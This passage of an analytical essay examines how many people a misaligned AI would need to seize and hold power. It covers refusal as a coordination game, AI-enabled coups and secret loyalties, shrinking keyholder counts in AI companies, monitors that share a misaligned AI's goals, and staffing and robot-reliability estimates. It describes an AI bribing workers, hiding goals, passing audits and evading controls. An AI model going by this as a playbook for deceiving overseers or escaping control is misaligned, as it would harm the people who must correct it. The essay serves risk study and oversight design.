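This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Suppose that all 1,000 technicians want to stop the AI, but each thinks the chance of success is 70 per cent. Joining is then worth 0.7 − 1.2, or −0.5 points, so nobody joins and the AI keeps the labour of 1,000 people who all oppose it. The refusal would also fail if only 550 of them believed the warnings, even if all 550 were brave enough to stop work.

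A refusal might instead spread from one person to the next, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in a 1978 paper on collective behaviour. At a site with 100 technicians, one might refuse alone, another after seeing one colleague refuse, another after seeing two, and so on, until all 100 have stopped working. If the AI bribes the second technician to wait until two colleagues have refused, only the first refuses, and the AI has defeated the refusal by bribing one person. Refusals in real workforces are probably harder to stop. If ten people were willing to refuse alone, and the others needed to see one colleague, two colleagues and so on, bribing one of the ten would make almost no difference.

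An AI might also stop people from finding out what their colleagues think. Arendt observed that terror works best when people are isolated from one another, which is why regimes that rule by terror depend on informers. An AI that carried a workforce's messages could inform on every worker at once.

People sometimes refuse together without planning. Arendt mentions a New York subway train with faulty doors, whose passengers would not get off when the transit authorities asked. They held up the line for four hours, affecting more than 50,000 people. The passengers could see one another, understood the request and risked very little by ignoring it. Technicians spread across many sites could not see one another, so they would need some substitute, such as a union ballot. If the ballot raised each technician's estimate of success from 70 to 90 per cent, joining would be worth 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5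 points, and all 1,000 would stop work.

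## The case that position matters more than numbers

The 1,000 technicians at the data centres have leverage over the AI because it needs their particular work. Some positions give far more leverage than a technician's. A hundred people who could together give an AI unmonitored computing power, command of a country's drones and the protection of a government would help it more than a million sympathisers. On this view, the number of helpers an AI needs isn't fixed, because the positions that matter change as organisations hand work over to AI.

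The most detailed account of that change is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the AI research institute Forethought. The paper is about people who use AI to seize power, not AI that seizes power for itself, so its argument needs some adjustment before it applies to a misaligned AI.

### Why plotters have needed other people

Forethought, like La Boétie, starts from a ruler's dependence on people who can refuse. Soldiers in established democracies are mostly loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be too, so a general who planned a coup would find few units willing to join. Past coups have often needed only a small part of the army, but the rest had to stand aside.

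An elected leader who tries to remove the limits on his own power faces the same difficulty, but more gradually. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson says such a leader has to find justifications that supporters and officials will accept, which rules out the most blatant moves.

### How AI could replace their cooperation

A leader could replace people who might refuse his orders with AI workers that obey only him, a trait Forethought calls singular loyalty. Nobody would have to present this as a plan for a coup. Suppose war with a rival seems close, and an army rushes to buy robots that can do everything a soldier does. The head of state is commander-in-chief, so it seems reasonable for the robots to follow his orders. Their developers train them to obey both the law and the leader, but don't settle which comes first. The leader then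 gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out. Davidson thinks a tenth of the force might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing during the crisis. Loyal AI workers could also make strikes futile.

An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this. If obedient AI systems already did the company's research, he could have them build a new generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could make its successors loyal to him too. Some of these might later design or run weapons. The army would test them, but by then the systems might be very good at passing tests. None of the officers who bought the weapons would have to be disloyal. In 2025, the plan would have needed a great deal of technical work by staff who might have objected, and the deception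 would have been easy to discover.

A few people might also have much better AI than anyone who could oppose them. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of companies at the frontier. Inside a company, AI may replace the researchers who now use the newest models every day, and leaders may restrict what the remaining staff can use while demanding unmonitored access for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of an executive and a few trusted researchers with such access. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. That is at least three times Karnofsky's figure of 300 million. With so much labour, a small group could design weapons without engineers who might report the group, or hack machines that an army already used.

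All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Loyal workforces and hidden loyalties would also matter much less if governments and armies kept AI out of important roles. The published probabilities are guesses. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another interview with Davidson, published by The Cognitive Revolution, mentions a likelihood of about 10 per cent over 30 years. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, guesses that a chief executive has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of using AI to become dictator, assuming that AI itself does not take over.

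### What carries over to a misaligned AI

Secret loyalty carries over most directly to a misaligned AI. An AI that hid its own goal and trained its successors to share it, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, would behave much like one that hid its loyalty to a chief executive. Nobody has to plant the goal, so there is no human plotter for colleagues to report. But the AI would have to manage the deception without help. Davidson points out that a plotter could use a million copies of a capable AI to teach a model to pass the auditors' tests. A misaligned model would have to pass those tests, and the company's own, without that training. He therefore expects secret loyalty to become feasible before an AI could scheme successfully on its own behalf.

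A misaligned AI would gain a great deal if a president replaced his soldiers with robots that only seemed to obey him, but nothing if the robots truly obeyed him. The AI could not order an army to make that replacement, so someone with legal authority would have to.

If one company were far ahead of its rivals, its AI would benefit from the lead as much as its chief executive would, because no equally capable system would exist to expose or resist the AI. But unlike the executive, the AI would not have the authority to exempt itself from monitoring, so it would have to defeat the controls or find someone who could lift them.

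### The leader who thinks the AI is his

An ambitious leader has the authority the AI lacks, and may want to use that authority for his own reasons. Forethought expects that a coup with a secretly misaligned AI might well succeed for a time, until the AI took power from the coup's leader. Davidson gives the example of a president who wrongly believes his AI is loyal and puts it in control of a robot army. The president would think he had seized power for himself, but he would be preparing the way for an AI takeover.

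In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a chief executive fears that the government will push him aside and has an AI make the company's future systems secretly loyal to him. A few compliant employees give him the access he needs because they think he is investigating spies. The systems spread through the economy, government and army, and he ends up as the power behind the president. The scenario assumes that the AI is loyal to him, but the group notes that if the AI were exploiting him and later turned on him, events would "look basically identical from the outside".

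This leader would be helping the AI unwittingly, although he would know that he was plotting against everyone else. His supporters might refuse to serve an AI but gladly serve him. He would give the AI political cover while believing that he was using it.

A human leader could stay in office for years while AIs held the real power. In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of Forethought's report, one commenter imagines AIs that are almost certain to end up in control but keep a human leader because he is useful in international politics. The commenter is unsure whether to call this a human takeover or an AI takeover. If the AIs had lasting control, it would be an AI takeover, though the leader might be slow to realise it.

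Filan suggested in the interview that this danger might deter plotters, since the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life and even a 5 per cent chance that the AI was deceiving him should put him off. Davidson replied that if a company was willing to release a model despite that doubt, making the model loyal to the company's head would not add much worry. But he accepted that a plotter would probably have to deploy his AI in the army faster than his rivals deployed theirs, so a real fear of misalignment would hold him back. The leaders most likely to go ahead would be those who trusted their AI the most, with or without good reason.

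### Whether the two risks rise together

Davidson argued in the online discussion that a misaligned AI could "divide and rule" by offering greedy people ways to increase their own power and gaining influence each time one accepted. He compared this with the Spanish conquest of the Americas. If good rules stopped people from seizing power illegitimately, the AI would have less to offer them. Davidson also expected anyone attempting a coup to take risks that would help a misaligned AI, such as training systems to fool audits and carrying out plans that no independent person had checked.

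A commenter objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race that makes AI dangerous. If an AI takeover would do 1 unit of harm and has a 30 per cent chance of happening, the expected harm is 0.3. A human coup that did 0.1 units of harm and removed that risk would reduce the expected harm to 0.1. On these assumptions, preventing coups could make things worse.

Davidson has argued elsewhere that human rule could plausibly be worse than AI rule, which would defeat this argument. Even if human rule is only a tenth as bad, the calculation holds only if coups are as likely where AI is dangerous as where it is safe. Another participant doubted that they are, because an AI that seized a country and handed it to its leader would probably be obedient. If such an AI had only a 2 per cent chance of taking over without the coup, the coup would raise the expected harm from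 0.02 to 0.1, counting the harm of AI rule as 1.

But handing over a country might not prove much about the AI's loyalty. In the same thread, a sceptic argued that a misaligned AI that had used people to take over the United States might go on using them while it gathered more power elsewhere. The risks of a coup and of a misaligned AI would also share a cause, since a country where a coup was possible had probably neglected the security and audits that would help to catch a misaligned AI. However, Davidson guesses that putting all advanced AI development into one central project would make a human takeover more likely and a misaligned AI less likely. The reasons to expect the two risks to rise together still seem stronger, at least before any coup has happened.

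### The keyholders of an AI company

Automation changes who could help a plot and who could stop it. For example, a person or an AI might try to give a company's next model a hidden goal. The table lists the people who could notice and prevent this, with invented staff numbers.

| Post | What the holders could do | Number while people do the work | Number once AI does most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
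| Researchers who shape the model's behaviour | Notice an unexplained change in training | 12 | 1 |
| Engineers who review code | Reject a suspicious alteration | 10 | 0 |
| Staff who test for hidden goals | Block the model's release | 8 | 1 |
| Security staff | Refuse or report unusual access | 6 | 1 |
| Executives who allocate computing power | Stop the project | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 40 | 5 |

Suppose each person independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the plot and raising the alarm. With 40 people, the chance that nobody raises it is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. With five, it is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. If one of the five is the chief executive who ordered the change, only four people might raise the alarm, and the chance that none of them does is about 66 per cent.

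A smaller staff would also contain fewer potential defectors. If one person in 1,000 is willing to help an AI, the chance of finding at least one is about 4 per cent among 40 people and 0.5 per cent among five. This would protect the company if the AI still needed a willing insider, but not if the AI, or another system that shared its goals, already did the work of the 35 who had left. An independent AI from a different developer might honestly do the checking those people used to do, so it matters a great deal which system replaces them.

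The remaining posts become more important. Davidson thinks the staff who give a model its final personality and goals would be best placed to make it secretly loyal, especially if they worked with the people who test it. If they could see the tests, they might not need the testers' help, which is one reason to keep the two teams separate.

A battalion commander can refuse to march on parliament, but that refusal would not stop a battalion of machines that take orders from elsewhere. The defence ministry officials who buy the machines and the technicians who set up their software would become more important. If one company's AI had designed most of the equipment, a single choice of supplier could matter more than the loyalty of hundreds of officers.

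### Closely watched posts

Organisations have the most reason to watch the people with the most useful access. A company keeps records of how it trained a model, and somebody might examine a stored copy five years later with better tests. Armies already worry about foreign spies and check what they buy. Davidson also doubts that one AI would directly run every weapon. An army might have hundreds of specialised systems, and making them all secretly obey a single master could be too difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe, because one must also explain why the means of correcting it fail.

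One explanation is that AI may do much of the monitoring. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, few people still look for suspicious activity by mid-2027, and the company has designed its AI monitors mainly to catch spies and hackers. If those monitors were copies of the misaligned AI, or had learned the same goals, they might report nothing.

Senior people can also weaken the controls on themselves. Forethought worries that chief executives could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce legal risk. It therefore wants security that holds even against the most senior executives, including a requirement that several people approve access. A president might not need to hide anything, because he could openly claim that the army must obey him. Even if investigators gathered all the facts, there might be nobody willing to act on them.

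The objection is therefore strongest for ordinary insiders and weakest for those at the top, who could do the most for an AI. The AI Futures Project thinks a concerned government could stop company insiders from making AI loyal to themselves much more easily than it could prevent misalignment. It recommends early disclosure of what AI companies are doing and, later, tamper-proof oversight of all their employees. Such oversight would make a chief executive much less useful to an AI, though it would not remove the AI's own hidden goals.

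## Physical work: how many people an AI would need to keep running

A chief executive could give an AI unmonitored computing power, but could not keep the computers running alone. That takes technicians, power station operators and people who make spare parts. The three views of how many helpers an AI would need first differ on these workers, mainly on how soon machines could replace them.

Cotra and Lee debated how many people an AI would need in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026. Cotra said the danger depends greatly on whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors or coerced workers might be enough.

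### What self-sufficiency requires

In an early 2026 essay, Cotra counts AIs as self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first they might fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient, but later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build buildings and power stations. To keep growing, they would have to find new materials when the old ones ran short and survive dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

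Self-sufficiency depends on what people have handed over to AI as well as on what AI can do. If an AI could run a power station but people still did the repairs, the AI might not have enough robots in place when the people died. Cotra thinks AI would take over such work within a couple of years of being able to do it, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work, and AI companies could buy suppliers that were slow to automate.

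In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages on the way to full automation, based on how much an industry's output would fall if people stopped working in it. At present, output in every major industry would fall to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters, for example, would stand idle if nobody farmed. An industry reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a computer now plays better without a human partner.

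Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything that goes into making and powering the machines that AI runs on. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's AI needs. She thinks automating production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough robots. Lee thinks that step would take decades.

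Adequacy in production falls slightly short of self-sufficiency. Suppose an AI population runs on a million chips that last six years each, so about 167,000 wear out every year. If the chip plants could make only 100,000 a year without people, production would be adequate, but the stock of chips would shrink to 600,000, at which point 100,000 would wear out each year. The AIs could survive at that size, provided they could also replace the machines in the chip plants and the machines that made those machines.

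An AI planning a takeover would care more about adequacy than about parity. Until production reaches adequacy, only people can do some of the work, and production would eventually stop if they all refused. Once it reaches adequacy, the AI could survive a general refusal, but its output might fall by 90 per cent or more, so it would still gain a great deal from people willing to work for it.

### The forecasts and the headcounts

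Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance it will never happen.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee did not dispute this. They disagree about how fast and how far that number will fall.

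Cotra asked Lee whether a weaker milestone might come much sooner, in which a thousand people doing unskilled physical work sustained an AI population. They would wear head cameras and take instructions from the AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people, and he hoped that people would not put up with it. Cotra explained that she was imagining millions of robots doing most of the work and thousands of people doing the remaining odd jobs, so her figure depends on the AI already having robots.

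Lee thinks an AI would need many people mainly because the odd jobs are scattered. People climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone must be at that mine to do whatever the robots there can't. A thousand people in one town could not cover all these places, even if each needed only a few hours of work.

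Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand production. If 50 million people now sustain AI and machines took over 99 per cent of their work, 500,000 people could sustain the same amount of AI. But if the industry then grew tenfold, it would need five million. An AI that stopped growing after a takeover could manage with 500,000.

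### Hands, repairs and know-how

The two also disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful very quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots do not yet have sensors that could record the signals a hand relies on. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for their cameras' weaknesses.

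Robots' clumsy hands may be less of an obstacle than they seem. Lee suggested that people could redesign machines with bigger knobs if robots were cheap and reliable. He sees repairs as a bigger obstacle. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

How much other work robots can do depends on how often they break down and how long repairs take. If each robot breaks down after 100 hours of work and another robot needs 50 hours to repair it, half of all robot labour goes on repairs. If a repair took 100 hours, the robots would spend all their time on repairs. If they lasted 1,000 hours and a repair took 50, only 5 per cent of their labour would go on repairs. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore turn a useless fleet into a productive one, which is a reason to expect progress to look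 slow and then become fast.

Lee is cautious because he has reported on robots that worked but did not spread quickly. He saw Starship's sidewalk delivery robots six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed on the verge of being everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, and the remaining errors took much longer to fix than people expected. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

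Cotra answers that once production starts doubling steadily, it is reasonable to extrapolate, as people do with solar panels. If companies made 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled production every year, they would have made over 12 million by the end of 2033 and about 100 million by the end of 2036, which almost exactly matches Cotra's ten years. But this calculation ignores robots that wear out, and it's only relevant if the robots can do the work.

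Know-how is harder to count. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from failing. People acquire this tacit knowledge by doing a job and cannot easily explain it.

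Tacit knowledge is also a problem for the plan with earpieces, because the AI can only direct an unskilled person if it knows what to tell them. A thousand obedient workers could do the manual work in a chip plant, but they couldn't supply the judgement of the engineers they replaced. An AI that lacked the engineers' knowledge would need particular experts, who would be few, hard to replace and well placed to refuse.

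Cotra replied that companies may train AI directly on skilled work in chip plants, because automating it is profitable. Otherwise, AI might become such a good learner that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubted that automation would be so profitable, since it would save wages but might not make a plant run much faster. Collier pointed out that a shortage of trained workers is one of the main obstacles to building chip plants in the United States, and Cotra argued that demand for AI chips would put companies under great pressure to build more. Lee accepted that new plants would be profitable, but he wasn't sure whether the obstacle was a shortage of workers or the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise abroad.

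Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something, but notes that engineers who can build airliners still cannot build a bird. If such a technology worked, most of the staffing figures below would no longer matter. Nobody has a good way to estimate when that might happen, and Cotra says only that it is hard to be sure the probability is very low.

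### The people in the supply chain

Cotra wants somebody to map the whole chain of AI production and count the people whose deaths would affect the AIs. Without that map, the best guide is the number of people who work in the companies and industries in the chain, though most of these also serve other customers. The figures in the table are round numbers from the mid-2020s, except the mining figure, which is an International Labour Organization estimate for 2019.

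| Link in the chain | People who work there | When their absence would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| One large data centre | About 50 to a few hundred permanent staff | Days to months |
| One gas-fired power station | About 20 to 40 | Hours to weeks |
| One American nuclear plant | About 500 to 800 | Hours to days |
| Hitachi Energy, a maker of transformers and grid equipment | About 50,000 | When a part fails and there is no spare |
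| TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips | About 84,000 | Several years, as chips wear out |
| ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | About 44,000 | Years, as the machines wear out |
| The semiconductor industry worldwide | More than 2 million | Several years |
| Mining and quarrying worldwide | About 21 million | Years, once stocks run out |

The data centre and its power station need perhaps a hundred people, and the AI would notice their absence almost at once. Most of the other workers it depends on are further up the supply chain, in chip-making, mining and equipment, and the AI could go without them for years.

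The totals could be too high or too low. An AI would need only some of TSMC's chips and a tiny share of the world's copper. But it would need small amounts of a great many things, and the workers who supply them rely on farmers, lorry drivers and doctors. That may be why Cotra's guess is in the tens of millions. A small group of workers can also matter more than a large one. For example, much of the high-purity quartz that chip-making requires comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina, which employ hundreds of people.

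An AI that wanted to grow quickly would need many workers it could do without if it only wanted to survive. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, published by the Washington policy institute CSIS, lists the electricians, pipefitters, welders, labourers and heating and cooling technicians needed to wire, cool and commission a data centre. It reports that industry leaders increasingly consider labour as much of a constraint as chips and power, and that one American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade.

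### A year with one data centre

Suppose an AI controls one data centre with 100,000 chips, the number needed to run a million of the AI copies Karnofsky describes. Including cooling, the site uses about 150 megawatts from its own gas-fired power station. How many people would the AI need to keep the site running for a year?

Somebody has to watch the power and cooling equipment day and night. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time worker covers about 35 of them after holidays and illness, so keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people. If the data centre has three such posts and the power station has another three, they need about 30 people in total. The power station also needs perhaps ten people for maintenance.

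Technicians also have to replace failed chips. If 8 per cent fail in a year, that is 8,000 replacements. At two hours each, they would take 16,000 hours, or a year's work for about nine people, which brings the total to 49 people. These inputs are guesses, but the total is close to the staffing of real sites, and most reasonable assumptions would give between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

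The AI could manage with fewer people, perhaps 20. If nobody replaced the failed chips, it would lose 8 per cent of its computing power but need nine fewer workers. It could also buy a spare turbine and run the power station partly by remote control.

Fuel is a bigger problem. The power station would burn roughly 250 million cubic metres of gas in a year, far more than it could store on site, so people would also have to run a pipeline and a gas field. A nuclear plant can run for 18 months or more without refuelling, but it needs hundreds of staff. Solar panels need no fuel and very few staff, but about 600 megawatts of them would cover some 12 square kilometres, and the site would need large batteries for the night.

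If society were still functioning, the AI could hire these people and buy its gas through ordinary companies, without recruiting any defectors. If society had collapsed, the AI would have to provide food, clean water and medicine for the 49 and their families.

Workers who learned the truth might also sabotage the AI. The formula for the chance that a group contains a defector applies to saboteurs too. If each of the 49 workers learned the truth and independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrecking something important, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95^49, or about 92 per cent. With 1,000 workers, it would be practically certain. An AI with a small staff could watch each worker closely, but losing one skilled person would do it more harm.

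### From a week to a decade

The number of people an AI needs depends heavily on how long it must keep running before robots can do the physical work. The next table extends the example, but its figures for a decade are much less certain than those for a year.

| How long the AI must last | What people must do | Rough number of people |
|---|---|---|
| A week | Deal with alarms and sudden faults | None to ten |
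| A year | Also maintain the power station and keep fuel coming | About 20 to 50 on site, perhaps a few hundred with the fuel supply |
| A decade without growth | Also overhaul turbines and replace pumps, batteries and electrical equipment | Hundreds to thousands, if the AI has stockpiled parts |
| A decade with growth | Also mine, make chips and the machines that make them, and build new sites | Hundreds of thousands to tens of millions |

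The last two rows differ because of stockpiling. If 8 per cent of the remaining chips failed every year, 43 per cent would still work after ten years, so an AI that wanted 100,000 working chips at the end would have to start with about 230,000. Older chips may fail faster, but there would be millions of chips in other people's data centres and warehouses, if the AI could take them. The AI would not need to replace chip-makers until its stock ran out.

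This weakens Lee's argument about tacit knowledge as a defence against takeover. An AI that wants to expand for decades needs the engineers in Taiwan, but one that has to survive for three years while it learns to build better robots does not. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that an AI would rely on existing infrastructure in this way. Yet the AI would have to learn very difficult trades while its equipment decayed. If the robots took 15 years instead of three, it would have to find the engineers it lacked or fail. People trying to stop it could also shorten the time it had by cutting off its fuel or destroying its transformers, which can take years to replace.

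### Robots in late 2026

Factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). But there are only 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, and 1,066 in South Korea, which has the highest ratio. The research institute Epoch AI notes that most of these robots follow scripted routines or have a person controlling them remotely. Their use is good evidence that machines can do repetitive work, but not that they could handle unexpected problems without human help.

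Humanoids are more relevant because they could work in places designed for people, but estimates of how many there are vary. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industry and professional services, excluding consumer and military models. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that two market research firms counted 19,100 and more than 22,000 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

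Counterpoint Research, the firm with the middle estimate, reported growth of nearly 300 per cent over a year earlier. By its count, makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Most of the growth came from robots that serve customers in places such as theme parks and shops. One theme park operator expected to have about 1,000 of them by the end of the year. Counterpoint said that use in manufacturing and warehouses was still at the proof-of-concept stage. The federation told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies collecting training data, and that car plants were testing them in single or double digits.

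The best-documented factory trials involve narrow tasks. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a robot from the company Figure moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech article from Centrum.cz, reports that the robot did the same operation throughout and that humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes.

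City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese bearing factory where 15 humanoid robots load parts with a success rate above 98 per cent. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. They take 35 to 40 seconds per cycle, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The article forecasts that wiring, welding and painting in car plants will remain beyond humanoids for at least eight years. It also reports that only about 500,000 hours of usable training recordings are available worldwide, while a general model typically needs tens of millions.

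One robot maker reports better results. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the company says its robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. It says the same model took as little as 12.9 seconds per part on another job, compared with a worker's 18. Neither trial tested what happened when the job changed. The head of a different company told Xinhua that humanoids could do individual processes well but still could not run a whole production flow without people.

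Unfamiliar places are a harder test, and probably a better guide to maintenance work. Figure tested robots in 30 homes where they had not trained, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Market Business News reports that they completed 56 per cent of the trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version that had not learned from the company's recordings of human behaviour. The improvement supports Cotra's view that better software can make existing bodies much more useful. But a power station would not run for long if nearly half of all repairs failed.

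### From failure rates to headcounts

The number of people an AI would need depends partly on how often its robots fail, because somebody has to deal with each failure. A robot that loads a part every 40 seconds does 90 an hour. At a success rate of 98 per cent, it fails almost twice an hour. Suppose a person takes two minutes to fix each failure, and an AI needs five million such robots, in line with Cotra's "millions". At any moment, 300,000 people would be fixing failures. If it takes five people to keep each of those posts filled, the AI would need 1.5 million people.

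| Share of loads that fail | People needed for five million robots |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 3,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 75,000 | 1,000 |

To get down to Cotra's thousand people, the robots would have to fail 1,500 times less often than those in the bearing factory. By Lee's argument, people also spend time travelling to scattered sites, which raises every figure in the table. Loading is among the easiest jobs in a factory, so the figures probably overstate how reliable the robots of 2026 would be at other work. But robots might fix many of one another's failures.

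Industry bodies disagree about how quickly this will improve. In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics said that mass adoption of humanoids as universal factory helpers would not happen in the near or medium term. Its members include makers of the conventional robots that humanoids might replace, so it has some interest in that forecast, while investors and Chinese state media have an interest in a more optimistic one. Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that China expects to produce over 100,000 humanoids in 2026, but PrimeBOT sells personal robots to consumers.

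### What would settle the dispute

Lee says he would change his mind if humanoids became much more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair, even if their hands stayed mediocre. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought only specialised machines, he would conclude that people were still doing the last 1 per cent. Cotra would watch the same trends, as well as robotic hands and the models that control robots, and would expect to move her forecast later if those models stagnated. Unlike Lee, she would count any machine that took over part of the chain, humanoid or not.

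Shipments are a poor measure for either of them, because they include robots that don't help keep a data centre running, such as those that greet visitors to a theme park. The robot maker AGIBOT has proposed measuring useful work instead, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. Its measure multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a benchmark. By this measure, 15 robots working 20 hours a day at 40 per cent of a skilled worker's speed would deliver 120 hours of work a day, as much as 15 people on eight-hour shifts. The measure would suit this dispute better if it subtracted the hours people spend supervising and repairing the robots.

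The most direct test would be to run a power station, chip plant or mine for as long as possible with nobody entering it or controlling it from outside, and to record when and why output fell. No company would do this at a leading chip plant, because a ruined batch costs too much. Cotra has pointed out a similar difficulty with research, where nobody would hand the work over to AI that was only just adequate. But strikes, storms and epidemics that keep workers away could provide some of the same evidence, and owners could publish how often staff have to intervene in normal operation. If the time between interventions grew from hours to months across the whole supply chain, including at chip plants, the number of people an AI needed would be falling towards Cotra's figure of thousands. If it grew at data centres but not at mines and chip plants, an AI might survive for a year with a few dozen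 workers but still need millions to last a generation.

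## Coups, conquests and occupations: how few seized power and whom they needed

Human usurpers have needed far more people to hold power for a generation than for a year. Sixty soldiers have overthrown a government, and a few hundred Spaniards set off the destruction of the Aztec empire, but such groups then depended on many more people to govern what they had taken. An AI, unlike them, might be able to do much of the governing itself.

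### How few soldiers a coup can take

The South African journalist Ruth First (1970), in *The Barrel of a Gun*, describes how small forces seized power in newly independent African states. Colonel Mobutu took control of the Congo's capital with 200 men. In December 1967, sixty paratroopers overthrew the ruler of Dahomey, now Benin. In Ghana, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 brought down the government in 1966, so the other 95 per cent did not have to take part. Some soldiers in a coup are only following orders, so even fewer people may know of the plot beforehand.

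A larger force can still fail. In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several political and military leaders, but gave up within four days.

About half of coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and open effort by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By October 2024 the updated data contained 491 attempts and 245 successes, according to *Coups and regimes*. Success rates vary greatly between countries. Haiti and Venezuela each had 13 attempts, but nine succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela.

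These figures leave out plots that governments stopped before anyone acted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from 54 to 41 per cent. The lower rate is also uncertain, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression, and real plots that their members quietly abandon may never come to light.

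Coups are much more likely to succeed when their leaders have high rank and political connections. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) compared coups led by officers in the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, with coups led by other officers. They counted a coup as successful only if the plotters held power for ten days. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their 191 attempts, and other officers in 29 per cent of 286. This supports the view that helpers' positions matter more than their number, although part of the gap may exist because senior officers can wait until they expect to win.

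### Why officers join a coup they dislike

In his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why coups succeed by treating them as coordination games, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this account with seeing coups as battles, which the stronger side would win, or as elections, which the more popular side would win. Singh thinks that officers mostly want to avoid a civil war and being on the losing side, so they try to work out which side their colleagues will support, and the side that most of them expect to win usually does.

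Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 10 points to an officer, being on the losing side is worth nothing, and supporting the government is worth another 2 points because he prefers it. If *p* is his estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed, he gains by joining it when:

10*p* > 10(1 − *p*) + 2

This is true when *p* is above 0.6. Even an army in which every officer preferred the government would go over to the plotters if each officer thought the plotters had a 70 per cent chance of winning. Officers can fail to stop a coup for the same reason that the 1,000 data-centre technicians kept working.

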